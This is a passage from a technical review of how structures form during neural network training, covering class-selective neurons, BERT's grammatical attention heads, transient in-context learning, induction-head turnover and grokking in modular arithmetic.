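
Ranadive and colleagues suggest that class-selective neurons help early in training because a newly initialised network behaves almost like a linear function, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Stacking linear functions produces another linear function, so the extra layers add little at this stage, and the network can learn only crude rules for telling classes apart. Any layer can learn such a rule. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry the output of one layer past the next, so class information from an early layer can reach the end of the network almost unchanged. The later layers can use it while their own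 features are still poor.

In support of this, they measured how similarly different modules represented the same images. The first module and the final layers were very similar during the first few epochs and much less similar afterward, which fits the explanation. But this similarity doesn't establish that the later layers relied on the early ones, since it would also be high if the later layers had not learned much yet. Ranadive and colleagues present the shortcut as speculation and say it remains unknown how early selectivity helps. Blocking the skip connections during the first epoch would test the explanation more directly.

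In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite the result in stronger terms, calling selective neurons a vestigial remnant of early training and using this to explain why selectivity harms performance. But the evidence covers only the first three modules of one family of image classifiers, and selective neurons in the last module clearly still have a function.

Selective neurons are also useful in some other networks. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that silencing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz in a general-purpose audio model impaired its recognition of musical genres, while silencing random neurons had no effect. Averages may hide differences between neurons even within one model, since *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) finds that some neurons become more selective as vision models grow, while the rest become less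 so. Both studies qualify the claim that selective neurons are leftovers, but neither varied selectivity during training, so they don't test whether early selectivity helps learning.

### Attention that follows grammar

A similar question arises about the grammatical attention heads in BERT, a language model. Linguists describe a sentence's structure by linking each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "birds build ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "build". Some attention heads in a trained BERT mostly connect words linked in this way, and different heads specialise in different kinds of link. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

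To measure it, they treated each head as a device for guessing parents. If αᵢⱼ is the attention from word i to word j, then the head's guess is

parent of word i = the word j with the largest value of max(αᵢⱼ, αⱼᵢ)

The overall score uses the most accurate head for each kind of link, such as adjective to noun. It is the proportion of words for which the chosen head identifies the correct parent. The score depends only on where the heads attend, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses that information.

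They measured grammatical ability separately, with the BLiMP test. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5.

Both scores rose suddenly. Chen and colleagues located each jump by finding the training step t at which the curve f bends upward most sharply:

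bend(t) = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps. The attention score jumped first, at what is called the structure onset, and the grammar score jumped later, at the capabilities onset. Both jumps fell within a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and their order was the same in all three seeds. All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual changes look sudden, but the jumps remained with graded scores.

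The sequence also appears in models that predict the next word, as most current language models do. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that the same attention score rose suddenly in several such models and that their BLiMP results then improved. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) describes changes in attention during a delayed improvement in grammar, with different heads changing most for different grammatical phenomena. These results make it less likely that the sequence is peculiar to BERT, but a timeline alone doesn't show that the heads cause the improvement.

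### Suppressing and promoting the heads

The penalty described earlier provides stronger evidence. For each pair of linked words, it counts only the network's strongest attention in each direction, so it acts mainly on whichever heads have specialised. The table shows the results after 100,000 and 300,000 training steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Attention between linked words | Loss, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
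|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the structure throughout lowered the grammar score at 100,000 steps from 0.74 to 0.67, and neither sudden jump clearly appeared. The gap is about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain, but it had not closed by 300,000 steps. On GLUE, a collection of general language tasks for which the researchers trained each model further, the suppressed models nearly caught up, scoring 0.69 against 0.74 at 100,000 steps and 0.73 against 0.74 at 300,000. The damage therefore seems concentrated in grammar, so it is less likely that the penalty just made BERT a worse model overall.

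The penalty might still affect something closely related to the heads rather than the heads themselves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that when they changed when the structure formed, the improvement in grammar still followed it. That would be an odd coincidence if the two were unrelated.

However, promoting the structure throughout training did not improve the model's grammar. The grammar score was 0.74 after 100,000 steps, and the loss was much worse. Similarly, across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, those whose attention followed grammar more closely did no better on BLiMP. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) also finds that syntactic probes, which try to recover sentence structure from a model's activations, do not explain how well models do on BLiMP.

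These findings may be consistent if a model needs only a certain amount of the structure. In the models with promoted attention, grammar began to improve before the attention score levelled off, which fits such a threshold. If all 25 ordinary models were above the threshold, the differences between them would not matter, and comparing finished models would not reveal the dependence.

### A structure that also gets in the way

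In the last row of the table, models with the structure suppressed for only the first 3,000 steps had a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps than ordinary models (1.75 against 1.77). The structure then formed earlier than usual, and its rise was larger.

Chen and colleagues explain this as competition between strategies. When they suppressed the structure, the loss had its own sudden drop at about step 6,000, and for a while these models did better than ordinary ones. They appeared to be learning to use more distant context. To test this, the researchers had the models fill in a hidden word in passages of different lengths. The suppressed models improved first on the longest passages and only later on shorter ones. They also concentrated less of their attention on the nearest words. An ordinary model that adopts the grammatical strategy early may learn less about using distant context.

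The early lead of the suppressed models is reasonable evidence for competition. Their advantage at 100,000 steps is weaker evidence. It is only 0.02, and the researchers chose 3,000 steps because that setting had the lowest test loss of those they tried, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. By 300,000 steps, both losses were 1.55.

The early suppression still affected the models' behaviour after its effect on the loss had gone. At 300,000 steps, briefly suppressed models differed more in their predictions from ordinary models than ordinary models with different seeds differed from each other.

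This competition may explain why the structure formed after a short suppression but not after a long one. The switch to the alternative strategy, at about step 6,000, separates the two cases. Chen and colleagues call the time before it a critical learning period, meaning an early stage in which a disturbance does lasting harm. They also give reasons to doubt the label, because a model that misses the first few thousand steps acquires the structure as soon as the penalty allows, and the benefit of the brief suppression fades.

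Aoyama and Wilcox found that language models' predictions match human reading times best at about the point when specialised heads form, and that the match then often gets worse as training continues. Suppressing the heads during training reduced this decline. Ablating single heads afterward gave mixed results that varied with the model and the text. They conclude that the formation of the heads changes what the model learns next, and that the heads themselves are not directly responsible for the poorer match. If they are right, ablating heads in a finished model would not identify the cause of the decline.

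### Whether finished models still use the heads

Recent studies of finished models reach different conclusions about whether grammatical heads still matter. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads that consistently attend from a verb to its subject in the smallest GPT-2. They used sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", which could continue with "blooming" if the subject is the flower or "made" if it is the bed. They then forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun.

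The score is 1 when the model predicts as if the true subject were the only noun in the sentence, and 0 when it predicts as if the wrong noun were the only one. The intervention lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject. Redirecting four random heads often had a comparable effect, so this score did not reliably distinguish the grammatical heads from random ones. A broader measure covering all possible next words narrowly did.

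Timkey and Linzen offer two explanations. Information about the subject may also reach the verb by other routes, or the heads may be left over from a structure that mattered earlier in training, as Chen and colleagues' work suggests. Timkey and Linzen could not test the second explanation because OpenAI has not released GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints. Their 48 sentences also cover only one type of construction.

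*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses the public checkpoints of the Pythia models to track how they make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key to the cabinets is". By step 2,000 of 143,000, the one-billion-parameter model got 99% of the test pairs right. At first, two heads in its last layer carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it stayed so until the end of training. Ten smaller models with different seeds also changed their leading heads, although their accuracy stayed fairly stable.

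The neurons that detect the subject's number changed less. All 21 that the researchers identified at step 18,000 were among the 42 they had identified at step 8,000. Many of these neurons kept their role while the route that carried their signal changed. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, more diffuse arrangement serves as a scaffold for the later one. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not disable the early heads and check whether the later head still took over.

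The later head is not vestigial, because replacing its output with an average value removed about two-thirds of the model's preference for the correct verb form. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) also found working grammatical heads in the same model. Amplifying three heads improved or maintained the model's BLiMP accuracy on sentences where a word such as "what" fills a later gap.

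The disagreement may come partly from how researchers choose the heads. Timkey and Linzen chose heads by where they attend, while Yao and colleagues chose them by their effect on the model's predictions. A head can attend to the subject without passing on much that the model uses. Chen and colleagues' score also relies on where heads attend, so the heads that score highly could include both working and vestigial ones.

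Chen and colleagues' experiment can't separate these possibilities, because they suppressed the grammatical heads from the beginning in every penalised run. In the image-classifier experiment, Ranadive and colleagues also tried starting their penalty at epoch 1, after selectivity had already risen, and the network kept its accuracy with little selectivity left. The lower grammar scores in Chen and colleagues' models could therefore mean that BERT needs the heads to learn grammar, or that it needs them whenever it uses grammar. Starting the penalty after step 30,000 and keeping it on would help to distinguish the two. A grammar score that stayed near 0.74 would suggest that BERT needs the heads only during learning, while a fall toward 0.67 would suggest that it still needs them afterward.

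## In-context learning that appears and then fades

Unlike BERT's grammatical attention heads, which were still present at the end of training, some structures disappear by themselves as training continues. The best-studied case involves in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its input to do a task without any change to its weights. In-weights learning relies instead on what training has stored in the weights. A model that reads "Zorvia Melk Tandor Quill Zorvia" and predicts "Melk" must have used the context, because the names are invented. A model that names Paris as the capital of France can rely on its weights.

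Transformers can produce the answer "Melk" with an induction circuit, which spans two layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Melk" attends to the token before it, "Zorvia", and records that token at the "Melk" position. In the second layer, an induction head at the final "Zorvia" attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "Melk", to the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that induction heads in early studies formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

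### A task with two possible strategies

The group that developed the clamping method described earlier also studied how in-context learning fades, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). They trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with 20 images and a fixed label. Every training sequence contained two labelled images and then a query, a third image for the network to label. One of the labelled images always came from the query's class, so the network could either copy that image's label or remember the class's label.

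Four tests separate these strategies. In the table, class X has label 24 during training, class Y has label 25, and the query is an image of X.

| Test | Labelled images in the context | What the answer indicates |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | X labelled 0, Y labelled 1 | 0 requires the pairing shown in the context |
| In-weights | Two other classes with their own labels | 24 requires memory alone |
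| Hybrid | Two other classes, one of them labelled 24 | 24 requires memory, but the network can choose between the labels it sees |
| Flip | X labelled 25, Y labelled 24 | 25 indicates in-context learning, 24 indicates memory |

Except on the in-weights test, the score compares only the two labels in the context, so guessing gives 50%.

In-context learning appeared early and dominated for a while. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network showed signs of both strategies, and its answers on the flip test shifted from the label in the context to the remembered one. In-context learning then faded, and the network came to rely on memorised class labels that it could use only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the context. The trained network scored 98.7% on the hybrid test. Even a much longer run got only 0.08% of the in-weights test right, where guessing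 gives about 0.008%, so this wasn't ordinary in-weights learning. Singh and colleagues call it context-constrained in-weights learning, and this report calls it the hybrid strategy.

### One layer changes its role

The two strategies use nearly the same second layer. Singh and colleagues showed this by combining layers from different checkpoints of one training run. Giving each checkpoint the second layer from the end of training hardly changed its behaviour, except for checkpoints from the flat period at the very start. An early first layer combined with the final second layer still did in-context learning, although the finished network no longer did. When they combined the first layer from one checkpoint with second layers from later ones, the behaviour stayed as it had been at the earlier checkpoint. The switch between strategies therefore took place in the first layer.

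During the in-context phase, first-layer heads at each label attended to the image just before it, as previous-token heads do. Later they attended mostly to the label itself. Singh and colleagues think the first layer was then supplying a stored, typical image for each label, but they could not verify this directly because the heads seem to store thousands of classes in overlapping form. If they are right, the second layer compares the query with the image the first layer has attached to each label throughout training. At first that is the preceding image, and later it is the stored one.

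The second-layer heads began as induction heads and remained essential to the hybrid strategy, so they are not vestigial. Removing them from the finished network would show that they matter, but not that they once supported in-context learning.

### Which strategy helps the other

In this task, in-context learning appeared before the hybrid strategy but was not a scaffold for it. In a prevention test, Singh and colleagues stopped first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training. In-context learning never appeared, yet the hybrid strategy developed much as before. A network with only one layer, which cannot form an induction circuit, also learned the hybrid strategy.

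The hybrid strategy helped in-context learning emerge. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences whose labels were randomly reassigned each time, so that only in-context learning could solve them. Its learning slowed greatly on a plateau, although in-context learning had emerged quickly when both strategies were possible. They then repeated the training with the second layer and output weights fixed at their values from the end of an ordinary run, when the hybrid strategy had taken over. This time, in-context learning emerged quickly.

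But the ordinary run had passed through an in-context phase, which might have shaped the weights they borrowed. To rule this out, they trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve and took second-layer weights from different points in that run. Weights taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences allowed a new network to develop in-context learning. Earlier weights didn't help, presumably because the useful circuitry had not yet formed. Later weights didn't help either, probably because they had become too specialised.

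Half-formed hybrid circuitry therefore makes in-context learning easier to develop. It isn't strictly necessary, since the group's earlier networks learned a similar task, with fewer characters, that only in-context learning could solve. The help also fades as training continues. When Singh and colleagues switched networks from the hybrid-only run to the ordinary data, those from early checkpoints went through a temporary in-context phase, but those from late checkpoints never did. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition".

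The researchers also tested whether in-context learning depended on a lucky choice of starting weights. Ablating three first-layer heads at the checkpoints where in-context learning peaked reduced performance on the in-context test to chance. But when they disabled the same heads from the start of training, in-context learning still emerged, only slightly later, so these heads were replaceable parts in the sense used earlier.

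### A toy model and a change in the data

To explain why the network abandons a strategy that it learned quickly, Singh and colleagues extended the toy model described earlier. List a now stands for the first layer's role in in-context learning, and a new list d stands for its role in the hybrid strategy. Lists b and c stand for the parts that both strategies share. The loss is

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × |a|² × |d|²

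E₁ is the error of the in-context strategy, which uses a, b and c. E₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy, which uses d, b and c. The constant μ makes the in-context strategy slightly worse in the long run, and α sets the penalty for keeping both a and d.

In the simulations, a has 20 entries and d has 160, which makes d slower to learn, so the in-context error E₁ falls first. But as long as μ is above zero, a loss of about μ × E₂ remains, and gradient descent keeps improving d. As d grows, the last term pushes a back to zero and in-context learning disappears. If μ is zero, perfect in-context learning reduces the main term to zero, and in-context learning stays.

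The researchers designed this model to reproduce the fading, so its success at that is weak evidence. In the model, the hybrid strategy also worsened briefly while in-context learning was forming, which they had not expected. They then checked the transformer and found a similar brief rise in its loss on the hybrid test.

Singh and colleagues also used the model to find a way to keep in-context learning. In the ordinary data, the matching image in the context shows the same character as the query in different handwriting, which makes the comparison harder, whereas a remembered label never varies. When they made the two images identical, in-context learning persisted. With the same change, in-context learning in 12-layer transformers showed no sign of declining. Without the change, it had declined but not vanished by the end of training, so the comparison in these transformers is less complete.

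Whether in-context learning appears and fades depends on the details of the task and network. With 1,600 classes and five images per class, it never emerged, perhaps because the hybrid strategy formed too quickly. Two-layer networks needed learned positional embeddings for in-context learning to appear, but larger networks did not. When the researchers added the feed-forward layers that most transformers have, in-context learning in one setting faded and later returned, so a strategy that seems final when training stops might have changed with more training.

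### A changing trade-off between loss and complexity

In-context learning also fades in a task where researchers can write down both strategies exactly. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 16 examples of the form

y = t · x + noise

Here x and t are lists of eight numbers. The network receives x and y but not t, which the researchers call the task. For each sequence, they drew one t from a fixed collection of M tasks and used it throughout.

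A network can memorise all M tasks and work out which of them best fit the examples. It can instead estimate t from the examples alone by ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while keeping the entries of t small. Ridge regression also works on new tasks, but memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks.

For networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression and later rose again as the networks specialised in their training tasks. Carroll and colleagues call this "transient ridge". Networks trained on very few tasks went almost directly to memorising them. Networks trained on 362 tasks or more approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

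Carroll and colleagues explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics, which deals with how evidence should change the preference for one model over another. For a solution with complexity λ, the result gives a score after n observations of approximately

score = n × loss + λ × log n

The theory predicts the solution with the lower score. Since n grows much faster than log n, complexity matters more at first and loss matters more later. As an invented example, suppose memorising has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression but a complexity 10 higher. Ridge regression then has the lower score until about 9,100 observations, when memorising overtakes it. More tasks make memorising more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, so the switch comes later.

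To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated complexity from how much the loss rose when they slightly moved a finished network's weights. As predicted, the complexity of the memorising networks increased with M and overtook that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary phase began. But it unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks. The theory also applies to gradient descent only by analogy. The formula implies that ridge regression should always give way eventually, and they have no firm explanation of why it didn't in networks with many tasks.

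Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that a similar trade-off describes behaviour in three settings, including linear regression and classification. They modelled a network's output as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising strategy, with weights that depend on each strategy's loss and complexity. After they fitted three parameters, the model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions not used for the fit. This strongly supports the trade-off as a description of behaviour, but it provides little evidence about circuits because the method doesn't examine a network's weights.

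A more recent account does not rely on competing circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied the regression task with kernel machines, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity to their training examples and so cannot develop new internal features. As the number of training examples grew, these machines also first generalised to new tasks and then memorised the training tasks.

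Turnbull and Simon propose that kernel machines learn the memorising solution piece by piece, starting with its simplest terms. A rough estimate of the answer multiplies three factors: an earlier example's x, its y, and the new x. Terms with up to three factors come close to ridge regression. Terms with more factors depend on finer details of the training tasks, and adding them pulls the predictions toward those tasks. On this account, the generalising solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one. The final solution would still contain it, so it would be neither a competitor nor a removable aid.

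Their experiments with kernel machines go up to 50,000 training examples, and beyond that they rely on theory. They also tested the idea on transformers by removing those finer details from the training tasks while keeping the number of tasks the same. Memorisation came much later, as the theory predicts. The explanation therefore probably applies to transformers in the regression task, but it doesn't overturn the findings of Singh and colleagues, who saw a layer change its role in a different task. None of the three regression studies prevented the generalising solution from forming, so they don't test whether transformers needed it before they could memorise.

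### Induction heads that come and go

Large language models keep the ability to do induction once they learn it, but the heads that perform it change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, the study of three models in the one-billion-parameter class described earlier, found this by testing every head separately at up to ten checkpoints per model. Pythia and OLMoE both lost strong early induction heads, while OLMo only gained new ones. Identifying the induction heads in the finished model and tracing them backward is simpler, but it misses those losses. It makes the circuit look stable, because about two-thirds of the final heads were already in place within the first 0.3% to 2% of training.

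The researchers also ablated the early heads at different checkpoints. In Pythia, removing three of them soon after the circuit formed lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points. Removing the same heads at the end of training had no harmful effect. They had become attention sinks, heads that attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text. In OLMoE, one early head instead came to attend to earlier copies of the current token. It no longer looked like an induction head, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss since the finished models scored only about 4% to 5% on this test. A head can therefore lose its characteristic attention pattern and still contribute to the same ability.

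The study's evidence about learning is observational, because it altered saved checkpoints but never the training itself. It also covers only one training run per model. The turnover also occurs outside induction. Yao and colleagues found that none of the models they examined had the same three leading heads for subject-verb agreement at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, suggest that induction heads are an intermediate stage in forming function-vector heads, which encode the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as naming a country's capital. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and no head changed in the opposite direction. In finished models with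 more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads that were not also among the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks about as little as ablating random heads.

A scaffold would be expected to show this pattern, but Yin and Steinhardt present the idea as a conjecture and say that testing it requires removing induction heads during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came close to running that test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model in the usual way, but left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a two-token sequence that had already appeared in the text. An induction circuit can predict such a token by copying, as with the second "Melk" in "Zorvia Melk Tandor Quill Zorvia Melk". The altered loss left out 31.7% of the tokens and removed most of the training signal for induction. After 5,000 steps,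 the model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random gave 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were left out rather than how many.

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers the model had to produce itself, such as naming capitals or translating words. At the end of training, average accuracy was 19.5% with the altered loss and 20.6% with the ordinary one. When the right answer did not appear among the examples, and so could not be copied, the altered model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. The ability emerged at about the same time in both models, and function-vector heads still developed in the altered one.

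These results suggest that models can learn such tasks without first going through the usual sudden growth of induction heads. The main comparison used only one seed per condition, although a larger pair of models showed similar trends. The altered loss also left some induction heads, though fewer and weaker than usual, and a small amount of induction early in training might be enough for the later heads to develop.

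## Grokking: whether memorising first helps a network generalise

Carroll and colleagues trained regression transformers that first found a general method and later memorised their training tasks. Grokking happens in the opposite order. A network that groks learns to answer its training examples almost perfectly, and only much later, often suddenly, gets new ones right too. Since the memorising comes first and later loses its influence, it could be a scaffold that helps the network reach the general solution.

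*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the effect in small transformers that filled in missing entries of arithmetic tables. The arithmetic was modular, which means numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 50 + 70 gives 7 modulo 113. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, and the network had to learn how the symbols were related from the entries it saw. In the paper's best-known run, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 reached near-perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy hardly improved before step 100,000 and took about a million steps to reach the same level.

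### How a network adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and worked out from its weights how it computes its answers. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on five circles at once, each with its own frequency k. The number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two inputs:

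cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compute a score for every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. The network needs several circles because, on any single one, some wrong answers score almost as high. The table shows this for 50 + 70, using the network's five frequencies, weighted equally for simplicity.

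| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 112 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 104 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Removing any one of these five frequencies from the finished network's output raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

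### Progress that test accuracy hides

Once Nanda and colleagues understood the final circuit, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while test accuracy stays flat. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the output to measure how well the developing circuit would do alone. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training examples to measure how well it could still do by memory.

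| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network shifts from memory to the trigonometric method without any visible change in its accuracy. Test accuracy jumps only in the cleanup phase, well after the network has learned the method, when it removes the memorised components that had been interfering with its answers to new questions.

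As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, researchers usually derive progress measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. These measures are better at explaining a sudden improvement than at predicting one. They also track only when changes happen, so they can't show whether memorising helped the circuit form.

### A stage or a rival

On one reading, memorising is a stage on the way to the general solution. It might organise the network's representation of the numbers into something that the circuit can then use. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) cites several studies in which generalisation follows memorisation, and an argument that memorising rare examples may be necessary for the best performance. Neither shows that memorising helps a network find a rule, because the studies establish only the order of events and the argument is about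 what a finished model has to store.

Memorising matters more when the task is to combine facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) concludes that grokking in such a task integrates memorised facts into reasoning circuits that had already formed. A model cannot combine facts it has not stored, so the memorised facts remain part of the finished solution.

On the other reading, memorising is a rival that the network learns faster and later abandons. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, based their version on weight decay, a common penalty on large weights:

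total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights)

A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network must store each new example, while the efficiency of a general rule doesn't depend on the number of examples. Above some critical dataset size, the rule is therefore more efficient, and training gradually shifts weight from memorising to the rule.

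"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" first tests this idea in a simulation where each circuit is a fixed lookup table and training can only change the strength of its influence. The simulation grokked when the generalising table was slower to learn but needed a smaller parameter norm to produce the same output. When both tables learned at the same speed, the delay disappeared. This shows that competition between circuits is enough to produce grokking. It can't rule out that memorising helps a real network generalise, because neither table could affect how the other formed.

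To test one of their theory's predictions, Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned modular addition perfectly and kept training it on a small subset of the same examples. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call "ungrokking". This threshold was the same regardless of the strength of the weight decay. They also found that test accuracy near the threshold sometimes rose late and only partially, though in just 6 or so of 200 runs.

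Ungrokking is good evidence that memorising and generalising compete, because a network with a complete general solution went back to memorising without seeing any new examples. Memorising could still help earlier in training, though. Singh and colleagues' hybrid strategy first helped in-context learning to emerge and then replaced it, so two strategies can cooperate at one stage of training and compete at another.

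### How much depends on the size of the weights

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the efficiency theory doesn't explain why networks can grok without weight decay, as one did in Power and colleagues' best-known run. They suspect that gradient descent has some other built-in bias toward efficient solutions.

Later evidence on the role of weight size is mixed. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that, for both modular addition and multiplication, the delay before generalising grows with the gap in weight size between the memorising solution and the general one. On a third task, where memorising did not need larger weights, the networks generalised without grokking. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grokked while their weights kept growing, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites a similar result on film reviews and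 images of digits. Shrinking weights therefore can't be the only way a network moves from memorising to generalising. These results are still consistent with the view that the two solutions are rivals, since they can compete for reasons other than size.

### More data and less room to memorise

Memorising does not seem to be a necessary stage. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 60% or more of the addition table, which left little chance to memorise, the networks generalised immediately and ended up with the same trigonometric method.

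A direct way to block memorisation is to supply new examples at every training step. A transformer trained this way to add five-digit numbers, a task with about 10 billion possible pairs, almost never saw the same sum twice, and its training and test losses fell together. The same kind of network grokked when it had only 700 examples to learn from. The contrast was the same for networks that learned to predict repeated stretches of random text by forming induction heads. They had no memorising phase when given fresh sequences, but grokked when given 512 fixed ones. So networks can learn these tasks without memorising particular examples when data is plentiful. But plentiful data also makes the rule easier to find, so memorising might still help a network that has few examples.

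*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) measured how strongly the amount of data affects when a network generalises, using 384 configurations of a small network. Doubling the data made generalisation come about four times sooner, compared with about 1.6 times for doubling the weight decay and only about 1.2 times for doubling the network's width. These are rough averages from a fitted formula that explained 73% of the variation.

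A network with ample capacity to memorise may also generalise without memorising first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) estimated how much information small transformers could store and found that some models with more than enough capacity to memorise a division table generalised without delay in at least one of ten runs. They also measured how long each model took to generalise and how long it took to memorise an equally large table of random answers. Larger models memorised faster, and grokking became consistent at about the size where memorising became faster than generalising. Across ten versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking began in models about a third smaller than predicted.

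This fits a competition between memorising and generalising much better than a sequence in which memorising comes first. The one weak point is that Song and Ye timed generalisation in ordinary training, when the network may also have memorised some of its examples.

### Changing only the starting weights

Larger starting weights make a network fit its training examples sooner, and often badly. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) adjusted the scale of the starting weights to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) describes a similar experiment that kept the data, network design and regularisation the same. As the multiplier on the starting weights increased, training changed smoothly from steady learning to grokking. Networks learned the same features either way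 but encoded them differently.

This is better evidence than the experiments with more data, because the training examples did not change. A network can evidently learn those features without a separate memorising phase. The difference in encoding is a small case of path dependence, so a finished network might carry traces of having grokked even if grokking did not improve its accuracy.

### Supplying part of the solution

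Researchers can also shorten the delay by giving a network something another network has already learned. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) describes a method that first trains a smaller, weaker model on the task and then copies its embedding, the table of numbers that represents each input symbol, into a larger model. With this embedding, the larger model skips the phase of pure memorising, even if the weaker one has only partly generalised. But the weaker model may have memorised while it was learning the embedding, in which case the method moves the memorising to another network and doesn't show that networks can learn without it.

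An embedding that no network had to learn avoids this objection. Song and Ye cite a demonstration in which researchers fixed the number embeddings on a circle from the start, and the network generalised immediately. But the researchers had supplied an important part of the answer.

The same caution applies to subnetworks. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) examines small subsets of the connections in grokked networks, chosen in the same way as the "winning tickets" discussed later. According to Song and Ye's summary, such a subnetwork learns with much less delay when researchers reset it to its starting weights and retrain it. Resetting the weights removes anything memorised, but the choice of connections still comes from a network that memorised first and generalised later. The result shows that a good structure can replace a long memorising phase, but not whether training could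 have found that structure without one.

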